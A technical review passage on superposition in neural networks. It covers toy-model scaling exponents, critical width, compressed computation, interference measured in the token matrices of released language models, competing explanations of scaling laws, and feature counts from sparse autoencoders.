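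The main experiments used 1,000 features and widths of 10, 15, 25, 39, 63 and 100. On average, one feature was active per input, with a strength between 0 and 2. A feature's frequency was proportional to 1 divided by its rank to the power α, and α ranged from 0 (all features equally frequent) to 2 across experiments.

Under weak superposition, the loss comes from the features the network leaves out. Leaving out a feature with frequency pᵢ adds about (4/3)pᵢ to the loss, since 4/3 is the mean square of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. If the network keeps the m most frequent features, its loss is proportional to the sum of 1/i^α over all ranks i above m. For α above 1 and n much larger than m, this sum falls as 1/m^(α−1). At α = 1.5, the network must be four times as wide to halve its loss. The measured exponents were close to α − 1, and the loss followed a power law only because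 the frequencies did.

Under strong superposition the network drops almost no features, so the loss comes from interference between them. When a single feature is active, the squared error in the readout of any other feature is proportional to the squared overlap between the two features' directions. This averages about 1/m if the directions are spread evenly through the m-dimensional space. The biases remove part of the error, but they have to be about as large as the overlaps they cancel, so the remaining error also shrinks as 1/m. This argument does not depend on the exact feature frequencies. In a larger set of networks, with 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024, Liu and colleagues measured exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three quite different frequency distributions.

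The exponent changes when frequencies fall steeply, because the directions are no longer spread evenly. Frequent features get longer vectors with small and nearly equal overlaps. About m²/2 features had these longer vectors, which matches the limit given earlier for the number of directions with equal overlaps. Liu and colleagues therefore consider an extreme case in which the m²/2 most frequent features contribute almost no loss, while the others are packed into a small angle where the network recovers them poorly at any width. The loss is then proportional to the sum of 1/i^α over ranks i above m²/2. The earlier sum started at m and fell as 1/m^(α−1), so starting it at m²/2 doubles the exponent to 2(α − 1).

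| Frequency of a feature | Predicted exponent, weak superposition | Predicted exponent, strong superposition |
|---|---|---|
| 1/rank | no power law (slow decline) | 1 |
| 1/rank^1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1/rank² | 1 | 2 |

The measured exponents for steep frequencies were close to 2(α − 1), but Liu and colleagues present the explanation as a conjecture, and it cannot account for all of their main experiments. At widths of 63 and 100, m²/2 is larger than 1,000, so the explanation implies that no badly read features should have remained.

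Experiments on these networks come close to measuring the benefit of superposition. When α = 1, the features outside the top 10 account for 61 percent of all activity, and those outside the top 100 for 31 percent. Widening the layer from 10 to 100 dimensions therefore only halves the loss if features cannot share dimensions. If they can, and the loss falls as 1/m, it drops to a tenth, so the ratio between the two losses grows fivefold. Over the same range, features per dimension fall from 100 to 10, because the number of features is fixed and the network already represents nearly all of them. Superposition therefore becomes more important when measured by its effect on the loss, but much less important when measured by features per dimension.

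### The critical width

Negative weight decay pushes every vector towards length 1 whether or not this reduces the loss, so these experiments don't show how many features a network would represent without it. *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) removed the weight decay and made all features equally frequent and important. In its main experiment, n was 10,000 and k, the average number of active features, was 50.

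Narrow networks split these interchangeable features into two groups. The features in one group had vectors of nearly equal length, and those in the other had almost none. Because lengths vary a little, Guo and colleagues count represented features with the formula

r = (Σ sᵢ²)² / Σ sᵢ⁴

where sᵢ is the length of wᵢ. If r features have equal lengths and the rest have length zero, the formula gives exactly r.

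As the layer widened, it represented more features, until it represented all of them at what is called the critical width. The number of represented features, r, was always larger than the layer's width, m, so superposition was present throughout. Features per dimension, r/m, peaked near the critical width and then fell. The loss declined slowly with width until about the same point, and roughly as 1/m after it.

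The critical width follows from comparing what it costs to drop a feature with what it costs to represent one. Dropping a feature costs (4/3)k/n on average, at any width. The cost of representing it comes from interference:

1. About k active features disturb each readout. Each contributes an average squared overlap of 1/m times a mean squared strength of 4/3, so the variance of the disturbance is (4/3)k/m.
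2. For every active feature there are about n/k inactive ones, and the network has to keep their readouts at zero. This takes a negative bias of about √(2 ln(n/k)) standard deviations.
3. The same bias also lowers the readouts of active features. Longer vectors compensate for this on average, but not exactly on each input, because feature strengths vary. The remaining error per feature is about (2/3)(k²/(nm)) ln(n/k).

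The two costs are equal at a width of ½ k ln(n/k). But each additional represented feature also disturbs all the others, and including this effect doubles the result:

critical width ≈ k ln(n/k)

For k = 50 and n = 10,000, this is 50 × ln 200, or about 265. The expression has the same form as the width compressed sensing requires.

The formula's form is more reliable than the number it gives. The derivation assumes that the disturbance is small, but at width 265 its standard deviation is still about 0.5, half the average strength of an active feature. The simple formula also predicts that the critical width should rise if feature strengths vary more, but in the experiments it fell. In Guo and colleagues' plots of the main experiment, the networks that represent every feature start at a width of 350. The experiments did support the predicted dependence on k. When Guo and colleagues varied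 k and divided each width by k ln(n/k), the transitions lined up.

This result also accounts for the two earlier findings. Below the critical width, the theory gives about 1/(p ln(1/p)) features per dimension, where p = k/n, and this does not depend on m. Elhage and colleagues saw the number of features double with the width in this regime. In the trained networks, the number of features per dimension is not quite constant, which is why it has a peak. In the main experiments of Liu and colleagues, k was 1 and n was 1,000, so k ln(n/k) is about 7. The formula is rough for so few active features, but all six of their widths were above 7, which fits the 1/m loss they found.

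Past the critical width, a network with a fixed number of features has no more features to add, so widening it must reduce the number of features per dimension. The table shows the results of applying Guo and colleagues' formulas to their main experiment. Losses are in thousandths per feature, and the benefit is the difference between the two loss columns.

| Width | Features per dimension | Variance of interference | Loss with sharing | Loss without sharing | Benefit |
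|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 29 | 0.18 | 2.4 | 6.4 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.06 | 0.8 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0.007 | 0.1 | 3.3 | 3.2 |

As a layer gets wider, features per dimension and interference both fall. The benefit of superposition first rises, because interference shrinks faster than the number of features that would go unrepresented without superposition. It then falls as the layer becomes wide enough to give many of the features their own dimensions.

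Whether a language model behaves like this depends on its width relative to its own critical width, and on whether the set of features it could represent is fixed. The critical width depends most on k, the number of active features. Doubling k nearly doubles the critical width and nearly quadruples the loss beyond that width. Guo and colleagues also tested features with unequal frequencies. The networks represented the rarest features last, which raised the critical width, while the frequent features took up more of the space and the loss fell. These tests covered only moderate inequality, with a frequency exponent of 0.2 in the main example, whereas Liu and colleagues measured an exponent close to 1 for the tokens of real text. With a very long tail of rare features, a network might keep representing more features as it widens, and its features per dimension might never start to fall.

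### Superposition and training speed

Superposition can affect how quickly a network's loss falls during training, as well as its final loss. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*. In their experiments, a fixed "teacher" multiplies each of 1,024 features by its own constant, and a "student" network learns to reproduce the result. Feature frequencies fall as 1/rank^α and the teacher's constants as 1/rank^β. To create superposition, they used a fixed random matrix to compress the features into a narrower space, where the student had to work.

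Without compression, the student learns each feature separately, at a rate proportional to its frequency. After t steps, it has learned the features up to a rank of about t^(1/α). The remaining loss is the sum of frequency times the squared constant over all later ranks, and it falls as t^(−(α + 2β − 1)/α). For α = 1.1 and β = 0, the loss falls only as t^(−0.09).

With compression, the exponent was about 1 at widths of 128, 256 and 512, whatever the values of α and β. If the power laws continue for long enough, reducing the loss tenfold takes ten times as many steps with an exponent of 1, but about 100 billion times as many with an exponent of 0.09. Chen and colleagues attribute the faster learning to mixing. Because features share dimensions, each adjustment to the student affects many of them at once, so the student learns rare and common features in parallel.

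However, the comparison doesn't isolate superposition, because the compressed student also has a bias and a ReLU, which the uncompressed one lacks. Chen and colleagues report that the exponent of 1 appears only with both, and they have no derivation for it. The exponent also describes only the middle of training, since the width still limits the final loss. It was about the same at all three widths, so the advantage does not grow with the network.

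### The compressed-computation dispute

Almost all of these networks only store features and read them back. Researchers have found it harder to establish whether training also leads networks to compute more functions than they have neurons. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of each of its inputs, and concluded that it computed these values in superposition. A later example that looked simpler turned out to be misleading.

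To test a method of splitting a network's weights into components, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, trained a layer of 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. They called the task compressed computation, but it is not the AND task of the 2025 paper with that title. With one neuron per function, the layer could compute 50 functions perfectly and ignore the rest, for an average loss of 0.0833 per function, because an ignored function has a mean squared error of 1/6. The trained network had a lower loss, apparently because it computed all 100 functions with 50 neurons. Braun and colleagues already suspected that the solution differed from superposition, because it seemed to depend less on sparsity than superposition should.

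*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina et al., 2026) traced the improvement to a side effect of the network's design. The network places its 100 inputs along random, slightly overlapping directions in a residual stream of width 1,000. A direct path carries the inputs past the neurons to the output, where the overlaps add a little of every input to every other. The neurons therefore have to correct this mixing as well as compute the ReLUs. Their target is ReLU(x) + Mx, where M is a matrix of small mixing terms, rather than ReLU(x) alone.

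Several tests pointed to M as the source of the low loss. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network no longer beat the 50-function solution on sparse inputs. When they made M larger, the loss fell further, up to a point. A network trained with the mixing immediately returned to the 50-function loss when trained further without it, so the network needed the mixing to keep the low loss, not only to reach it. The neurons' weights also lay mostly within the 50 strongest directions of M. Bhagat and colleagues could not fully reconstruct the trained solution from M, which may be why their title includes the word "probably".

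In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the direct path, which eliminated the mixing, and tried different losses. With squared error, their network again computed half of the functions and ignored the others. With the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 26 times lower than that of the best solution they tested without superposition. Every exponent they tried above 2 produced the same kind of solution. Stefan Heimersheim is an author of all three papers, so the dispute is partly Heimersheim correcting his own work.

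A higher exponent penalises large errors more. Under squared error, one error of 1 adds as much to the loss as four errors of ½, but under the fourth power it adds as much as sixteen. Ignoring a function completely therefore increases the loss much more than computing every function with a small error.

In the resulting network, each input activates its own set of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 inputs. To test whether these sets identify the inputs, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations caused by one input onto another input's neurons. The strongest output was then always the second input's. They also built a network by hand from such sets, using only three adjustable numbers, and its loss was just 12 percent higher than the trained network's. The design resembles the random neuron sets in the proofs of Hänni and colleagues, although those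 proofs concern ANDs of on/off inputs. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) accepts both findings and adds that the output stage is a linear readout, the kind with the strictest width requirements.

Training can therefore produce computation in superposition, but whether it does in this task depends on the loss function. Developers use neither of these losses to train language models, and none of the three papers tests the loss they do use. The main experiments also have only one size, 50 neurons and 100 functions, so they don't show whether functions would share neurons more or less in a wider layer.

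## Measurements on the weights of released language models

In the small networks, strong superposition made the loss fall as 1/m. Liu and colleagues tested whether the same holds for released language models in four families: OPT (125 million to 66 billion parameters), GPT-2 (four sizes), Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion) and Pythia (70 million to 12 billion). Nobody has a list of a language model's features, so they needed a stand-in whose directions they could read directly from the weights.

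### Tokens as features

The output matrix has one row of m numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The model scores each token as a candidate for the next one by taking the inner product of its row with the final residual stream vector. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If the rows for "cat" and "dog" overlap, a vector that points towards "cat" also raises the score of "dog".

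Liu and colleagues treated each token as one feature, which they call a naive mapping, so n is the vocabulary size. No row in any of the models had length zero, so every model represents every token, even though the vocabulary is many times larger than the width. By this standard, all the models, from smallest to largest, are in strong superposition. The exponent of real token frequencies is close to 1, which is also within the range where the small networks' loss fell as 1/m.

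To measure overlap, they scaled each row to length 1, took the inner product of every pair of rows, and averaged the squares. The average fell roughly as 1/m, although the data were too noisy for them to fit a line. We can learn little about training from this result, because random directions would give the same average and no arrangement of so many tokens could make it noticeably lower. It mainly shows that training leaves the tokens spread over most of the available space.

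The connection to the loss needs a further argument. Suppose the final vector has length 1 and points exactly along the row of the correct token, and every row has length s. The correct token scores s, and a token whose direction has overlap c with it scores sc. The loss is then

ln(1 + Σ e^(sc − s))

where the sum runs over all the wrong tokens. If sc is small, e^(sc) is approximately 1 + sc + s²c²/2. The 1 contributes the same amount at any width. The sc terms mostly cancel because some overlaps are positive and others negative, and what remains reflects which tokens can follow the same text. The s²c²/2 terms cannot cancel, and they average s²/(2m). Row lengths hardly changed with model size, so the part of the loss that depends on width should fall as 1/m.

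### The effect of doubling the width

Liu and colleagues then measured each model's loss on the four text collections and fitted

L = C/m^a + L₀

with the same C and a for every model, and a separate L₀ for each of the 16 combinations of family and text collection. L₀ covers the unpredictability of the text and anything else that doesn't depend on model size. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04. The Chinchilla models gave a second estimate. Their size-dependent loss falls as N to the power −0.35, and N grows as m to the power 2.52, so the exponent for width is 0.35 × 2.52, or 0.88 ± 0.06.

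If the exponent were exactly 1, doubling a model's width would halve the part of its loss that depends on size. With an exponent of 0.91, that part falls by 47 percent, and with 0.88, by 46 percent. The rest of the loss, L₀, does not change. In the Chinchilla family, a model twice as wide has about 5.7 times as many parameters.

The three quantities behave differently here. The table compares the smallest and largest Pythia models, treating tokens as features. It assumes that overlaps follow 1/m and that token frequency is inversely proportional to rank.

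| | Pythia-70M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 512 | 5,120 |
| Tokens per dimension | 98 | 10 |
| Average squared overlap | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
| Share of text made up of tokens outside the m most common | 40% | 20% |

Tokens per dimension fall tenfold, but only because the vocabulary stays almost the same size. The number of features is fixed in advance, so this measurement can't be used to tell whether larger models represent more features per dimension. Interference between any two tokens also falls tenfold. The last row is a rough guide to the benefit of superposition, because without shared dimensions the output matrix could represent only about m tokens. By this estimate, the benefit halves but is still large, because even the 12-billion-parameter model couldn't represent the tokens that make up a fifth of its text without superposition.

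*Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites Liu and colleagues for the claim that superposition is more pronounced in larger models. It uses the claim to explain why Pythia-70M gave different results from two larger models in one experiment, since the smallest model should have the weakest superposition. Liu and colleagues did not find this. They classed Pythia-70M as strongly superposed, like the other models they studied, and if tokens are the features, it is the most crowded model in its family. They found that the overlap between pairs of tokens shrinks as models grow. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same first author, correctly describes the result as an error that falls in inverse proportion to width.

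### Overlap in the embedding matrix

*Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) studies the embedding matrix, the table where a model looks up the vector for each input token. It covers 45 open models, including several newer and larger than those Liu and colleagues studied, such as DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 and Llama 3.1 405B.

For each model, Guha computed the cosine similarity between every pair of token vectors, which is their inner product after scaling both to length 1. Most similarities were close to zero, but some pairs, such as "cat" and "Cat", were much more similar because the tokens are related. To separate incidental from meaningful similarity, Guha set a threshold, ε, at the mean similarity plus two standard deviations. Guha presents ε as a heuristic estimate of how much overlap the model allows between unrelated directions.

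ε was below 0.1 in 31 models and above 0.2 in the other 14. Those 14 models are mostly narrow, and their average similarity is often far above zero. Guha concludes that these models do not use superposition in their embeddings.

Nearly all of the models in the high class have tied embeddings, meaning that they use the same matrix for embedding and output. In untied models, a token's input and output vectors are almost at right angles, so the two uses seem to need different vectors, and the single vector in a tied model has to be a compromise. Tying doesn't explain the whole split, since a few tied models, including some from Google's Gemma family, are in the low class. But the effect of tying can easily be mistaken for an effect of scale. In the Qwen2.5 family, ε drops from 0.21 in the 3-billion-parameter model, which is tied, to 0.075 in the 7-billion-parameter model, which is untied.

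The two studies also conflict on the tied Qwen2.5 models, where Guha's embedding matrix is the same matrix that Liu and colleagues analysed as the output matrix. Guha's ε for the 0.5-billion-parameter model is 0.36. However this divides between the mean and the standard deviation, the average squared overlap must be at least 0.36²/5 = 0.026, or 23 times 1/m. Some of the models therefore lie far above the 1/m line, which may be one reason the data of Liu and colleagues were noisy. The same matrix also counts as strongly superposed by their criterion but as not superposed by Guha's.

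The conflict probably comes from using cosine similarity to measure interference. Adding the same vector to every row of an output matrix can make the rows point in similar directions, but it changes every token's score by the same amount, so softmax gives the same probabilities. Garg and colleagues' construction, in which nearly parallel features all remain readable, relies on the same kind of shared vector. A high average similarity is therefore poor evidence against superposition and poor evidence of harmful interference.

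### Do larger models choose tighter orthogonality?

Guha then estimated how many directions would fit into each model's space if none overlapped by more than ε. The formula comes from an experiment that trained sets of up to 32,000 vectors to keep their largest overlap as small as possible. In its simplest form, the number of directions is at most

m · exp(mε²/1.293)

Guha calls this number the model's representational capacity. It is an upper limit on how many directions could fit, and a model may use far fewer. It is extremely sensitive to ε. At width 8,192, raising ε from 0.05 to 0.09 raises the capacity from about 240 million to 200 trillion. It also depends on the formula. For Llama 2 7B, the simple version gives about 2.2 billion directions, while the version used for Guha's published estimates, which has more fitted constants, gives 40 million. Guha considers the absolute numbers unreliable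 and recommends using them only to compare models.

Within the low class, wider models tended to have a smaller ε. They would have far more capacity if they had as much overlap as the narrower models, so Guha suggests that larger models end up with tighter orthogonality rather than maximum capacity. Guha leaves open whether this is because only a limited number of directions are useful, because wide models need smaller overlaps to remain stable, or because ε is related to some other aspect of model size. Few of the models are wider than 6,000, and nobody has run an experiment that changes only the width.

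The fall in ε with width may have a simpler, geometric explanation. Overlaps between random directions shrink as 1/√m, where m is the width, so their ε, which is 2/√m, also falls. The table compares this baseline with Guha's values for three model families and leaves out the smaller Qwen2.5 models from the high class.

| Model | Width | ε | ε for random directions | Estimated capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
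| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 0.065 | 0.031 | 40 million |
| Llama 2 13B | 5,120 | 0.068 | 0.028 | 510 million |
| Llama 2 70B | 8,192 | 0.100 | 0.022 | 8 × 10¹⁵ |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.055 | 0.031 | 6.4 million |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 0.044 | 0.022 | 44 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 0.048 | 0.016 | 120 billion |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3,584 | 0.075 | 0.033 | 120 million |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5,120 | 0.053 | 0.028 | 15 million |
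| Qwen2.5 72B | 8,192 | 0.061 | 0.022 | 8.5 billion |

The trend is inconsistent within families. In Llama 2, ε rises with width, although Guha regards the 70-billion-parameter model as an exception. The widest model in each family has the largest ε relative to random directions, at 4.5 times the baseline for Llama 2 70B, 3.1 times for Llama 3.1 405B and 2.8 times for Qwen2.5 72B. The widest models are therefore less orthogonal than random directions of the same width, but their estimated capacity is still the highest in their family. These data provide little evidence that larger models gain orthogonality at the expense of capacity.

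The baseline also weakens Guha's conclusion that training packs embeddings far more efficiently than chance. Guha reasons that only about 277 random directions would fit within Llama 2 7B's ε, while the model has 32,000 tokens. But that limit holds only if no pair overlaps by more than ε, and many pairs of tokens do, such as "cat" and "Cat". Applying Guha's own definition of ε to 32,000 random directions gives 0.031, less than half the model's value.

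### Tokens are not concepts

A language model has to represent much more than its vocabulary, including people, facts, grammatical roles and the state of an argument. A larger model may well represent more of these, while the vocabulary stays the same. Liu and colleagues accept that the vocabulary may be only a lower bound on the number of independent things in language. If the number a model represents is larger than its vocabulary and grows with model size, features per dimension could rise without any sign of it in the output matrix.

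Neither study measured the middle layers, where a model would hold most of these concepts. Guha hypothesizes that the geometry there is similar, because attention and MLP layers also read the residual stream through inner products, so overlapping directions cause the same problem. Guha proposes measuring the middle layers directly to test this. Shi and colleagues accept the measurements as evidence about the output matrix, but not as evidence that interference explains how the loss falls across the whole network. They call for tests of whether measured interference predicts changes in loss.

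Part of the result should carry over to concepts. If a model spreads its feature directions fairly evenly, interference between a typical pair should also shrink in the middle layers as the model gets wider, however many features there are. But total interference also depends on k, which neither study measured.

### Other explanations of the power law

Many theories predict that loss falls as a power of model size, so a good fit does not show that superposition is the cause.

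The most common explanation attributes the power law to the data. If a model learns skills or facts in order of frequency, and a larger model learns more of them, the loss falls with size in the same way as in the small networks with weak superposition. This doesn't fit well if the features are tokens. A tenfold increase in width only halves the share of text made up of tokens outside the m most frequent, where m is the width, whereas an exponent of 0.91 means that the same increase reduces the size-dependent loss to 12 percent of its former value. But skills need not have the same frequencies as tokens. If their frequency fell as 1 divided by rank to the power 1.9, a model that learned one skill per dimension would have an exponent of about 0.9 without any superposition.

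In another theory, the data lie on a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, and a larger model approximates a function on that surface more finely. One version predicts that loss falls as N to the power −4/d, where d is the number of dimensions of the surface. The Chinchilla exponent of 0.35 would require d to be about 11. In their conference talk slides, Liu and colleagues reply that this theory does not seem to involve strong superposition, and that superposition might change the value of d measured from a model's activations. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports scaling laws in models trained on random walks through graphs, which is a separate problem for the theory because the data are sequences of discrete tokens with no obvious manifold. The paper leaves open whether superposition could explain these scaling laws.

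Averaging is harder to rule out because it also predicts a loss proportional to 1/m. If many neurons do the same job with independent errors, the errors partly cancel, and the average squared error falls in inverse proportion to the number of neurons. Liu and colleagues reply that averaging describes a model with more neurons than it needs for each task, while superposition describes one with too few. The theories do differ in this way, but they predict the same exponent, so measuring the exponent can't show which kind of model we have. An experiment that changed the overlaps at a fixed width could help distinguish them.

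Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, instead predict how loss falls with the amount of training data. They use two measurements of a text collection: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades as they get farther apart, and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the model sees more context. Their formula has no free parameters and matched the results of GPT-2-style and Llama-style models trained on two text collections. It does not address width, so it could be true alongside a 1/m law. But it conflicts with a broader claim by Liu and Gore (2026), two members of the superposition team. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, they argue that the exponents for training data, width and depth are fixed at ⅓, 1 and 1, and that differences between datasets mostly change the coefficients, whereas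 Cagnetta and colleagues derive the data exponent from each dataset's statistics.

### Separating width from depth

Developers usually make wider models deeper too, so a fit that uses only width includes the effect of depth in its estimate of width's effect. Qwen2.5 14B and 32B both have a width of 5,120, so the formula above predicts the same loss for them, although the 32B model has more than twice as many parameters.

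Liu and colleagues originally replied that the size-dependent loss is the sum of a width part and a depth part. For a given number of parameters, the best shape balances the two, so they should shrink at similar rates as models grow. If the width part falls as 1/m, the total would then fall roughly as 1/m too. This argument makes the measured exponent compatible with their theory, but does not show that width is responsible for it.

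In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) fitted a formula with separate power laws for width, depth and training data to 203 data points from the Chinchilla models. The exponents were 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data. The formula's average error was 0.4 percent, and it did as well on data held back from the fit. They excluded the 40 points with the highest losses, mostly from early in training, but excluding more hardly changed the exponents.

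The width exponent is more reliable than the depth exponent. When they repeated the fit on resampled data, the depth exponent came out at 1.01 ± 0.02, which is hard to reconcile with an uncertainty of 0.3 in the main fit. They also acknowledge that they did not derive the formula from first principles. They attribute the depth part to averaging, in which most layers make similar small updates to the residual stream and their errors partly cancel. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) objects that this does not explain why the layers are so similar.

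If both parts do follow inverse laws, that explains why the original exponents were slightly below 1. Liu and Gore calculate that at the best shape, the width part of the loss is twice as large as the depth part. In the Chinchilla models, depth grew roughly as the width m to the power 0.67, so the depth part falls as m to the power −0.67. The combined exponent is the weighted average, ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 0.67, or 0.89. The measured values were 0.91 and 0.88. If this is right, doubling the width without adding layers would reduce the size-dependent loss by only a third, instead of nearly half.

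When developers divide computing power optimally between model size and training data, Liu and Gore's formula puts the data, width and depth parts of the loss in the ratio 3:2:1. The width part comes from interference, so interference would cause about a third of the loss that scaling can remove, at every model size. This part would shrink as models grow, but no faster than the parts from data and depth.

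The evidence for separate width and depth laws comes mostly from one set of models. Liu and Gore describe their width and depth results for Pythia as less conclusive, because that family covers a limited range of sizes. In the Farseer family, depth is exactly proportional to width, so the data cannot separate their effects.

Sun, Yang and colleagues provide a small independent check. They trained models in 152 configurations at 12 parameter budgets, from 300,000 to 50 million, and found that the best depth grew as the parameter count N to the power 0.46. Since N is roughly proportional to depth times the square of width, the best width would grow only as N to the power 0.27. Liu and Gore's equal exponents for width and depth imply that both should grow as N to the power ⅓. To match this result, Liu and Gore's formula would need a width exponent about 1.7 times the depth exponent. But Sun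 and colleagues' models are tiny, and Liu and Gore expect their laws to hold only for large, well-trained ones.

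## Counting features with sparse autoencoders

A model's vocabulary is a ready-made list of features, but it is about as long for a small model as for a large one. To learn whether larger models represent more concepts per dimension, researchers first have to find the concepts, most often with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network trained to express a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is called a latent, and researchers often treat the number of latents as a rough count of the model's features.

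### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector h from one place in the model and processes it in two steps:

1. The encoder gives each latent i a strength, zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·h + bᵢ), where eᵢ is a vector and bᵢ a number that training adjusts.
2. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction dᵢ by its strength and adds the results to a fixed vector b₀, which gives the reconstruction ĥ = b₀ + Σ zᵢdᵢ.

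Training minimises the average of

|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ zᵢ|dᵢ|

over a large sample of activations. The squared term is the reconstruction error. The sum is a penalty on the total strength of the active latents, and the constant λ sets how much the penalty counts. It pushes most strengths to zero on any one input. The penalty includes the length of dᵢ because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid it with tiny strengths and very long directions.

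The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues compress a list of feature strengths into a few dimensions. A sparse autoencoder is meant to do the reverse, recovering both the strengths and the feature directions from the compressed vectors alone. If each of a model's activation vectors is a sum of a few feature directions, those directions should allow an accurate and sparse description of the activations, and each latent should correspond to one feature.

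The researcher chooses the number of latents before training, so an autoencoder with a million latents is not evidence of a million features. Evidence has to come from the results of training, such as how many latents go unused and how well the others reconstruct the activations.

### The 2024 dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. Many of the latents had a recognisable meaning. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and each autoencoder explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations.

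Many latents were dead, which means that they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.03 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million |

The largest dictionary therefore had 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones. It still missed some of Sonnet's features, so the slower growth in live latents is not a sign that Sonnet was running out of features. Sonnet could name every London borough, for example, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 percent of the boroughs in that dictionary.

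Whether a concept had its own latent depended mainly on how often the concept appeared in text. Templeton and colleagues checked between 100 and 200 concepts each from chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A dictionary was more likely than not to include a concept once the concept's frequency reached slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, this is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

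The rule implies that the dictionary's size largely determines which concepts a researcher finds. The model may still represent a concept that has no latent of its own, since latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" could together identify New York City. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of all the features. They estimated that finding the rest with their method, across all layers, would take much more computing power than training Sonnet did. Anthropic did not publish the model's size, so outsiders can't calculate the number of live latents per dimension.

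A month later, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues described a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Their design, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents on each token and sets the others to zero, so training can minimise reconstruction error without a sparsity penalty. To prevent dead latents, they started each encoder vector in the same direction as the matching decoder vector and added a loss term that trained dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones had missed.

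Only 7 percent of the latents in this dictionary were dead, which left about 15 million live ones. That is more than in Anthropic's largest dictionary, which had twice as many latents in total. The two language models may have different numbers of features, but the training method alone can explain a difference this large. In some of OpenAI's tests, up to 90 percent of latents died when no measures were taken to prevent it.

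Gao and colleagues also fitted a scaling law for the reconstruction error. With 32 active latents per token, it comes to about

error = 0.20 + 1.49 × D^(−0.163)

where D is the number of latents, and an error of 1 means doing no better than always predicting the average activation. For 16 million latents the formula gives 0.30. Even an infinitely large dictionary would leave an error of 0.20. The part that a larger dictionary can remove also shrinks very slowly, and halving it takes about 70 times as many latents.

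### Models of different sizes

To test the effect of model size, Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders on a series of smaller models with GPT-4's architecture and training setup. With 32 active latents per token, larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and adding latents reduced their error more slowly. We would expect this if larger models represent more features. But they published the result as a plot, without the models' widths, so we can't tell whether the number of latents needed per dimension also rose.

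Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) make a similar comparison in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, using open models whose widths are public. They mainly studied how much data an autoencoder needs, but they trained dictionaries of the same size on three Qwen3 models, using a layer near the middle of each. They also trained dictionaries of four sizes on Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows their best results with 1.28 billion training tokens and 32 active latents per token. Explained variance is 1 minus the error, on the scale used above.

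| Model | Width | Latents | Latents per dimension | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2,048 | 32,000 | 16 | 0.796 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 32,000 | 8 | 0.743 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 16,000 | 4 | 0.653 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 32,000 | 8 | 0.681 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 64,000 | 16 | 0.703 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 128,000 | 32 | 0.720 |

The same dictionary size explains less of the larger Qwen3 model, but it also gives that model half as many latents per dimension. A fairer comparison would give Qwen3-8B 64,000 latents. Koriagin and colleagues did not test this, but on Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same width, going from 32,000 to 64,000 latents added 0.022. The gap between the Qwen3 models is 0.053, so if Qwen3-8B gained as much as Llama did, it would still be 0.031 behind the smaller model and would need more latents per dimension than that model to catch up.

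The number of latents needed to close the gap is very uncertain. If each doubling of the latents keeps adding about three quarters as much as the one before, as in the Llama results, it would take eight or nine times as many. Under the formula that Koriagin and colleagues fitted to the same results, it would take more than 60 times as many. Both figures are far above the twofold difference in width.

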